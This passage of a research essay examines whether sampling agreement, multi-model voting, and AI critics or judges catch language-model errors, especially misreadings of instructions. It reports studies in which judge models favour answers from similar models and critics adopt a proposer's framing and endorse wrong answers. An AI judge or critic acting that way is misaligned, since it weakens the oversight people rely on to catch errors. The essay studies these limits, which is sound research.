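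A different problem with the MBPP results is that some of the intended readings are arbitrary. One description that *When Prompts Go Wrong* rewrote to be incomplete reads "Write a function to get items from a dataset", but the tests expect the *n* smallest items, which no reader could infer. The example still counts against clustering. The instruction is so open that the model should ask what is wanted, but if it wrote the same program ten times, clustering would not reveal the need to ask.

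Other rewrites are harder to defend because they clearly describe a different function. A task about whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit became the simpler "Write a function to check if two numbers differ." In a supposedly contradictory version of a task about swapping upper and lower case, lowercase letters become capitals and capitals stay as they are. A model that follows these descriptions has understood them, so its samples should agree. The highest rates of unanimous failure, which came from the contradictory tasks, are therefore the least trustworthy measure of misreading.

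The original MBPP descriptions avoid this problem because nobody altered them. Richter and Papadakis name twelve of the 378 descriptions as underspecified, about 3%, while unanimous failures affected 10–16%. The twelve may be only examples, but the figures suggest that true misreadings could be a minority of the unanimous failures on the original benchmark.

### Why the questions miss the main error

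Richter and Papadakis also simulated a clustering method asking its questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs for a task. If the programs fell into more than one group, it asked a question, and a second model, given the intended program, answered as the user. GPT-4.1-mini then tried again with the answer added to the description. Once all its programs fell into one group, it stopped and returned one of them.

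The questions raised the success rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, and on the incomplete tasks from 32.7% to 51.3%. This was still far below the 75.8% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. On underspecified HumanEval tasks, the rate rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% achieved with the original descriptions.

Of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, 23.0% ended in a wrong program without the user being asked any questions. Another 25.7% ended in a wrong program after the user had answered at least one. Slightly more than half of the remaining failures therefore came after the method had detected an ambiguity and asked a user who knew the answer.

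The reason is that the method's questions can only be about differences between the programs it has. One request was to check if two numbers differ, but its author wanted to know whether they differ in exactly one bit. In an invented case, all ten programs test for ordinary inequality, but some ignore tiny rounding differences between decimals. The model's question is whether to ignore rounding, and the user says no. The programs then match, so the conversation ends without any mention of bits. A real user might volunteer the missing fact, but the question gives them no reason to.

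Richter and Papadakis report that unanimous failure on these tasks rose from 23.0% before any question to 48.7% at the end. The questions removed disagreement between the programs more reliably than they removed errors. A conversation ends only when the programs match, so every failure left at the end is unanimous by construction, and the rise doesn't mean that the questions made the code worse.

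### Whether models ask on their own

A model could instead decide for itself when to ask a clarifying question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClarifyCodeBench* with 419 tasks, made by deleting one to three pieces of information from LiveCodeBench problems. For each deletion, annotators wrote the key question that would recover the missing information. One ambiguous description in the paper contains the phrase "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

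At each turn, a model had to either ask one question or write the final program. If its question matched a key question, the model received the answer. Otherwise, it received a reply that the point was not ambiguous. The main score rewards asking early. A key question asked at turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the maximum possible total. With one missing detail, a model that asks about it on the first turn scores 1, one that asks on the second turn scores 0.63, and one that never asks scores 0.

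The highest score among the six models was 0.30, by DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12 and asked 0.29 questions per task, though the average task needed about 1.65. With time to think, Claude asked slightly fewer questions and scored the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per task, more than it needed, but scored only 0.29 because many of them were not about what it needed to know.

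These scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because some deletions left no real gap. In one example, the annotators removed a sentence saying that a stack of cards never runs out. The description still specifies 100 starting cards and at most 100 operations, so the stack can't run out. In another, they removed a worked example of a shortest palindrome, but the task is still to find a shortest one. Neither task needed a clarifying question, so a model that gets one wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

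Newer models also ask too few questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same tasks. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself when to ask, 59% of its questions were key questions, but it covered only 15% of the key questions. *ClarifyGPT*'s clustering method, averaged over the four models, covered 28%, but only 17% of its questions were key questions. Asking when samples disagree finds some gaps that the models would otherwise miss, but it also produces many needless questions.

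*CONTRA* also introduces a method of the same name that doesn't depend on disagreement between samples. A model first lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the description already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the majority outputs for the two answers differ on at least one input. This can reveal an alternative that the model would never have written unprompted.

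The method covered 38% of the key questions on average, and 45% of its questions were on target. Within about four rounds of listing, the models had listed most of the key questions, along with many unnecessary ones. So the models could often name the missing information when prompted to look for it, even though their ordinary behaviour gave no hint of it. The method had little effect on the final code. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the underspecified tasks with it and 62.5% when deciding for itself when to ask.

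Disagreement between samples is also a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the answer. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, six models read ten of their own answers to a factual question and then chose whether to answer, decline or ask for clarification. Without this procedure, they asked or declined on about 3% of questions. With it, 55–64% of the questions each model chose to clarify were ambiguous, close to the 58.5% in the whole set. The models often confused ambiguity with their own lack of knowledge. For example, when samples named different actors for a film role, a model might suppose that there were several adaptations when there was only one.

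### Consistent errors in factual questions

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that disagreement between samples also misses errors on factual questions, where the cause is usually a false belief rather than a misreading. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. The models date from 2024, and the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

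Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. They scored each by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across different meanings, scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have no spread to measure.

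The results for probes are more informative because probes don't depend on repeated sampling. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same set of questions, the probes scored 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. The model's internal activity therefore differs between many of its self-consistent errors and its correct answers, though less clearly than it does for inconsistent errors.

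The proposed improvement adds a second model, the verifier, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A second probe examines the verifier's internal activity, and the method takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the detection scores on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The idea came from comparing Qwen2.5-14B with the much larger Llama3.1-70B, which consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen got consistently wrong.

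The verifier's size seems to have mattered more than its family. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to one set of science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 0.836 when the verifier was also a Qwen model and 0.845 when it was a Llama model. With verifiers of about 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama.

Tan and colleagues also gave the probes information that a clustering method lacks, by training them on answers already marked right or wrong against a reference. Training a probe to recognise misreadings in the same way would first require someone to label many outputs by whether they matched what was intended.

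#### When the most consistent model is no more accurate

Ding provides the largest test of agreement as a measure of confidence. Fifty-three students on a graduate course ran GPT-4.1 family models on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, drawing 50 samples each time, or 265,000 in total. An entry is one student's result for one question under one condition. Agreement is the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, and an entry is right if that answer is right.

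Agreement between samples correlated positively with correctness under every condition, but only weakly or moderately (rank correlations of 0.20–0.59). The table shows how much better the odds of a correct answer on GPQA were when agreement was at least 0.8.

| Model | All entries right | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
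| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but agreement between its samples was the least informative. When they agreed, the chance of a right answer rose only from 48% to 52%. GPT-4.1, which Ding calls the frontier model, was the largest of the three, but it dates from 2025 and has no reasoning training, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The step-by-step results suggest that reasoning makes agreement more informative.

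A small follow-up with newer models gave mixed results. On 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of 0.8 on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark, as Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

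Part of the agreement between samples came from the order of the options rather than the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and drew new samples. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with the options in one order could not have revealed this, because the order affected all of them in the same way.

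## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Fifty samples from one model can share an error because of something as trivial as the order of the answer options. Asking other models should help if separately built systems fail on different inputs. Software engineers tested that assumption on human programmers long before language models existed.

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs in the A310's slat and flap controls, which disconnected if the programs disagreed.

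### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same Pascal program. The program read radar data, evaluated 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

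Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

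In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults in this experiment came from the specification. An earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's ambiguities, and they told every student whenever a question revealed a general flaw. These steps removed most of the opportunities for misreading, yet the students' programs still failed together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for the opposite conclusion, that programmers share interpretations of ambiguous specifications.

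#### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require any contact between programmers. Let *θ(x)* be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability *θ(x)*². Averaging over all inputs gives

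P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Liu's formula for the shared-error floor uses the same idea. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate it with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Chance that a random program fails |
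|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

Voting can even increase the failure rate. At least two of three programs fail on an input with probability 3*θ*² − 2*θ*³, which is greater than *θ* when *θ* is between one half and 1. In this example, a majority of three fails 0.63% of the time, slightly more than one program alone. A shared misreading is an extreme case, with *θ* close to 1 on every input where the misreading and the correct reading give different outputs.

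Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that work by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, so

P(both fail) = E[*θ*ₐ] × E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance between their failure probabilities is negative, and they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Models trained by different companies might count as different methods in this sense, but only if the differences in training change which inputs are hard.

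### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents in June 2026. The agents ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Cursor's Composer 2.5. Each model tried to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests against a reference program. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

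On one million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for about three quarters of the expected number. Using different agents or languages did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

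Most of these failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Although the specification was clear enough, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains the points.

Ron and colleagues identify an ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles. The specification leaves open whether to measure the interior angle, up to 180 degrees, or the complementary one, up to 360. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but near a threshold the specification's limited-precision comparison can give different answers for the two angles. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured a different angle from the reference program.

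#### What voting removed

The researchers also simulated majority voting by every possible set of three programs. Mean failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for one program to 130.99 for three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 sets never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The published totals show which failures voting removed. They fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on 10 other inputs. At least two of the 18 programs appear in 5,406 triples, and both of the other two appear in 46. The sum is 5,452, exactly the reported number of triples that ever fail. The pattern also reproduces the mean of 130.99.

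| Mean failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by 18 programs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| Shared by two programs | 0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| All other failures | 229.9 | 0 |

Voting eliminated the failures that programs didn't share but hardly reduced the main shared one. The geometry mistake affects 37.5% of single programs and still causes 31.3% of triples to fail. A larger panel would fail less often because most of the programs (30 of 48) avoid the mistake. If 30 were wrong and 18 right, triples would fail on those inputs more often than single programs (68.7% versus 62.5%).

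The ten failures shared by two programs probably come from the ambiguous angle conditions. If so, misreading accounts for about 2% of the 429 coincident failures. Ron and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis of the code points mainly to geometry.

Littlewood and colleagues report that voting by three programs in the 1986 experiment made failures about ten times rarer on average, although some triples were less reliable than some single programs. With programs written by coding agents, voting made failures about three times rarer. The choice of model also mattered. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's agent, failed on any input, so two of them in a triple would always outvote a faulty third.

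#### The 200 tests

Every program in these counts had already passed 200 tests whose expected outputs came from a correct program. A program with a misreading that changed the output on 2.3% of inputs would have had only a 1% chance of passing them all, while one with the geometry mistake had a 92% chance. The agents also received 15 worked examples before they started. The experiment therefore measures the errors that remain after an independent reference has removed the common ones, and a pipeline without such a reference can't be expected to be as reliable.

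Screening can also affect diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. In this case, screening rejected only four programs for wrong outputs, so it can't have hidden many misreadings. This specification was hard for the models to misread, but many everyday requests are much less precise.

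### Twelve models on unambiguous problems

The Launch Interceptor Program is a single task, but in July 2026 Pato Nogueira and colleagues published a broader test with 224 programming-contest problems. They tested twelve models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and six smaller open models. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

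For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, chance predicts two shared failures. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, rising to 71.8% on edge cases. However, the calculation treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that a few hard tests would produce some of this overlap even if the models had nothing else in common.

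Voting raised reliability, the chance of passing every test on a problem, only slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Only 68% of the retained programs were fully correct, so these figures may leave out the edge cases. Five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24% for five from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS-120B reached alone.

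The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that those that failed in different ways often shared the same mistake. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the size of a grid instead of examining its layout. Comparing only which tests fail would therefore miss some of the similarity between models.

This study can provide almost no evidence about shared misreadings. Pato Nogueira and colleagues deliberately used problems with precise descriptions and one correct behaviour, and their basic tests would have removed most programs that misunderstood the task. The results show that models can fail together for other reasons, so a joint failure alone doesn't show that any model misread the instruction.

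### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail on the same input but return different outputs, so a vote may expose the error. A shared error stays hidden only when the wrong answers match, and matches are easy to count on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the published answers of 349 open models on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. These models are now well behind the best available.

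Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time when both were wrong. The models tested agreed 60% of the time. The HuggingFace questions mostly have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

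The chance rate may be too low, since some models favour particular answer letters. Ali (2026) studied the answers of 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that letter preference was the largest pattern in their errors apart from overall skill. But the pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain much of the agreement between stronger ones. Ding used a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model gives each wrong letter. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still seemed to share some wrong answers, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to settle the matter.

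The 60% figure is also easy to misinterpret, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70, each is right alone on 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. On 8 of those 10, they choose the same wrong option, so they agree on 80% of their joint errors by Kim and colleagues' measure. But if the second model checks the first by answering the questions itself, it misses 8 of the first model's 20 errors, or 40%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which here gives 8 out of 30, or 27%.

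Some studies measure more directly how little a larger panel adds. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes/no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items (5.7%). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. With a correlation of *r*, *n* answers are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.65. Models from the same family didn't make clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

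### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may not solve itself as models improve. On Helm, two wrong models agreed about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the increases were 6.6 and 5 points, so the developer mattered slightly more there.

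Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA starts from the probabilities that two models assign to each option. For one question, the probability that both would choose the same option is the sum of *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*) over all the options *o*. The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the average of this probability over the questions.

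Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and each question has *m* options, then

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1)

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1. Suppose the two models above answer four-option questions with full confidence. They agree on 78% of the questions, while independence predicts 65.3%, so CAPA is 0.37. If they had matched on only a third of their joint errors, CAPA would have been 0.23. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it gives 0.375 in both cases.

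CAPA is still positive in the second case because the models tend to miss the same questions. It therefore reflects both missing the same questions and choosing the same wrong answers to them, but only choosing the same wrong answer hides an error from a checker.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then used a metric called CAPA to measure each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause of the rise. Using a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to reduce similarity much.

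In the same paper, nine open models judged written answers by 39 other models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

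There is some support from newer models. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Gemini judges alone (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding a weaker model to a panel may therefore make the panel's errors more independent, but the model's extra mistakes can still make the vote less accurate. On a second benchmark, the frontier judges' advantage in accuracy largely disappeared, and the difference in correlation was also less clear.

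In programming, by contrast, Pato Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that strong models avoid simple mistakes that weaker ones share. On one problem, for example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. They also measure overlap by counting failures on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues count identical wrong answers. Both findings could be true, but they don't support a general rule that models' errors become more similar as the models improve.

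Faulty answer keys could also create part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions in 100 and every good model gives the true answer to both. Those two questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% of the apparent errors of one that scores 90%. The better models would seem to share more errors without having become more alike. In the estimation study, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so bad keys weren't the main cause there, but those models were small and made many real errors.

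### Ignorance, convention and misreading

Models can share an error because they all lack a fact, all apply a habitual method where it doesn't work, or all misread the question. A document or a search can supply the missing fact. If a critic has learned the right method, it can flag the wrong one, as it could in the circle calculation. Correcting a misreading requires information about what the question's author meant.

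*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, contains examples of all three. For this benchmark, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues asked 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, 305 four-option questions without web search. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Like Liu's estimate of *s*, this figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed.

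A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer that some model had given. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote at the same average accuracy, about 0.75, would have scored about 0.98. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so the researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. This result supports Liu's point that a panel is useful when nobody knows which model is best.

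The researchers examined the ten hardest questions to find out why nearly every model failed. Three showed shared ignorance, since two referred to a resolution that the models hadn't received and the third depended on a court ruling from after their training data ended. On two more, the correct option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete answer, which is closer to a shared convention. One question about state contracts was ambiguous, and all 15 models got it wrong. Another contained an error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

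Among the ten, only the ambiguous question was likely misread. However, the benchmark's experts had reviewed every question and edited most of them, so few ambiguous ones should have remained. The other studies also differ in the possible causes of their shared errors and in whether anyone could tell those causes apart.

| Study | Shared errors it can contain | Can it separate the causes? |
|---|---|---|
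| Ron and colleagues | Mainly ignorance and convention, with misreadings that affect few inputs | Yes, by reading the code |
| Pato Nogueira and colleagues | Ignorance and convention, with hardly any misreadings | Partly, on 15 problems |
| Kim and colleagues | All three, as well as faulty answer keys | No |
| Goel and colleagues | All three, as well as faulty answer keys | No |
| Manrique and colleagues | All three, as well as flawed questions | On the ten hardest questions |

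The high agreement rates on the leaderboards don't measure how often models share a misreading, because misreadings can account for only part of the agreement on those questions. To measure that part, researchers would have to record which reading led to each wrong answer.

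## Do critics and judges notice a misreading in the work they review?

In most of those studies, the models answered each question without seeing one another's work. But critics and judges read the implementer's answer, and often its reasoning and tests, before deciding whether anything is wrong.

A reviewer that sees the answer can adopt its misreading, just as a tester that reads the code first can. In task 294, this can happen because the code already fixes what counts as a "value". If the implementer also explains that decimals are numbers too, the reviewer has a reason to accept that choice.

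Seeing the answer could also help a reviewer notice a misreading, because code makes choices explicit. A line that keeps both integers and decimals might prompt the reviewer to ask whether the author wanted both. Few experiments have tested this, so most of the evidence comes from how reviewers handle other kinds of error.

### Self-critique without outside feedback

Early studies had a model review its own answers. Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that, without outside feedback, this often failed to help or made the answers worse.

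Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, ran longer loops with GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 proposed a solution, a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to check it, and any criticism went back for another attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The four tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning how to rearrange blocks, and solving the block problem with its terms disguised.

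| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program says only right or wrong | Valid answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, largely because GPT-4 rejected valid answers and replaced them with worse ones. It accepted wrong answers much less often, between 0.5% and 19% of the time. Rejecting a valid answer is the opposite of accepting a misreading, and the tasks' formal rules leave little room for misreading.

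The outside check helped even though it gave almost no detail. GPT-4 solved 28% of the number puzzles and 68% of the block problems when it was asked the same question up to 15 times, until a program accepted an answer.

In newer work, the effect of revising varies with the task. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, told small open models to revise their answers without telling them what was wrong. On IFEval, a set of writing instructions whose requirements a program can check, the share of requirements met rose from 84% to 87%. On GSM8K word problems, accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, because Llama-3.1-8B changed 69 of its 265 correct solutions to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to find a requirement it missed, but has nothing further to consult once it has finished a calculation. If so, revision should help a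 model fix a requirement it overlooked but do little for one it misunderstood.

### Critics that remember earlier rounds

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built a system for open problems in mathematics. One instance of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof, another criticises it, and the first revises it. The critic keeps a memory of earlier versions, but the system resets it every three rounds. When a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic also reads it, and the system returns the proof as a solution only if both accept it.

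The system attempted ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge, and expert referees judged six of its proofs correct up to minor revisions. On the tenth problem, the critic with memory accepted a version of the proof seven times, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees also found that proof incomplete.

The arrangement may make fresh critics look stricter than they are. They read only versions that the other critic had already accepted, so they could disagree only by rejecting. The seven versions probably also shared the same gap, so the rejections are closer to one piece of evidence than seven. The result still fits the idea that a critic becomes too ready to accept a proof after following it through several rounds.

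The critics also made mistakes on other problems. On the third, they rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On the eighth, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unproved technical claim.

Schmitt and colleagues then showed GPT-5.5-Pro the eighth proof again. It partly identified the weak step but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recommended major revisions and reported that a substantial piece was missing. It also agreed with the referees' reports after reading them, but it may simply have been deferring to experts. The change after the human solution is more informative, because the model already had the faulty proof and needed something to compare it with.

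These were gaps in proofs rather than misreadings. The misreadings appeared when mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, contributed 30 of their own open problems and reviewed 21 of the outputs. Nobody reported a false proof of the problem they had posed, but two outputs correctly solved an easier problem instead. GPT-5.5-Pro had screened every problem beforehand to check that it was self-contained and accurately stated, but this didn't prevent the two misreadings.

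Schmitt and colleagues write that the critic is unlikely to catch a misreading because it shares the author's reading of the problem, and that detecting one takes an expert who knows the intended meaning. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a misreading can survive in a system whose mathematics is otherwise very good. Starting the critic fresh, as Sion and April also did with their verifier, removes the influence of earlier rounds, but the critic still works from the same problem statement.

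### Inheriting the proposer's frame

A critic can adopt the implementer's interpretation of a problem even on its first reading. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then read the exchange and judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

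The Gemini and Claude pairs worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids before and after a hidden rule is applied, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The other pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems. The table's third column comes from the published counts, and the last two columns show what share of all answers were wrong but accepted by the judge.

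| Proposer and critic | Judge | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Judge's wrong acceptances, no critic | Judge's wrong acceptances, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 27% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 37% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 53% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

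The critics objected to only 1–16% of the right answers, so they erred mainly by accepting wrong ones, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier study. Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed right answers only about 1.9 times as often as wrong ones, which makes its approval weak evidence that an answer is right.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label a selection of the transcripts to find out why. It found what they call frame inheritance in 85–100% of the critics' mistaken endorsements. The critic had accepted the proposer's rule or way of dividing up the problem, and checked the answer against that instead of the problem statement. Claude Opus found the same pattern in 89–100% of the judges' wrong acceptances on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, judges more often repeated someone's claim without checking anything.

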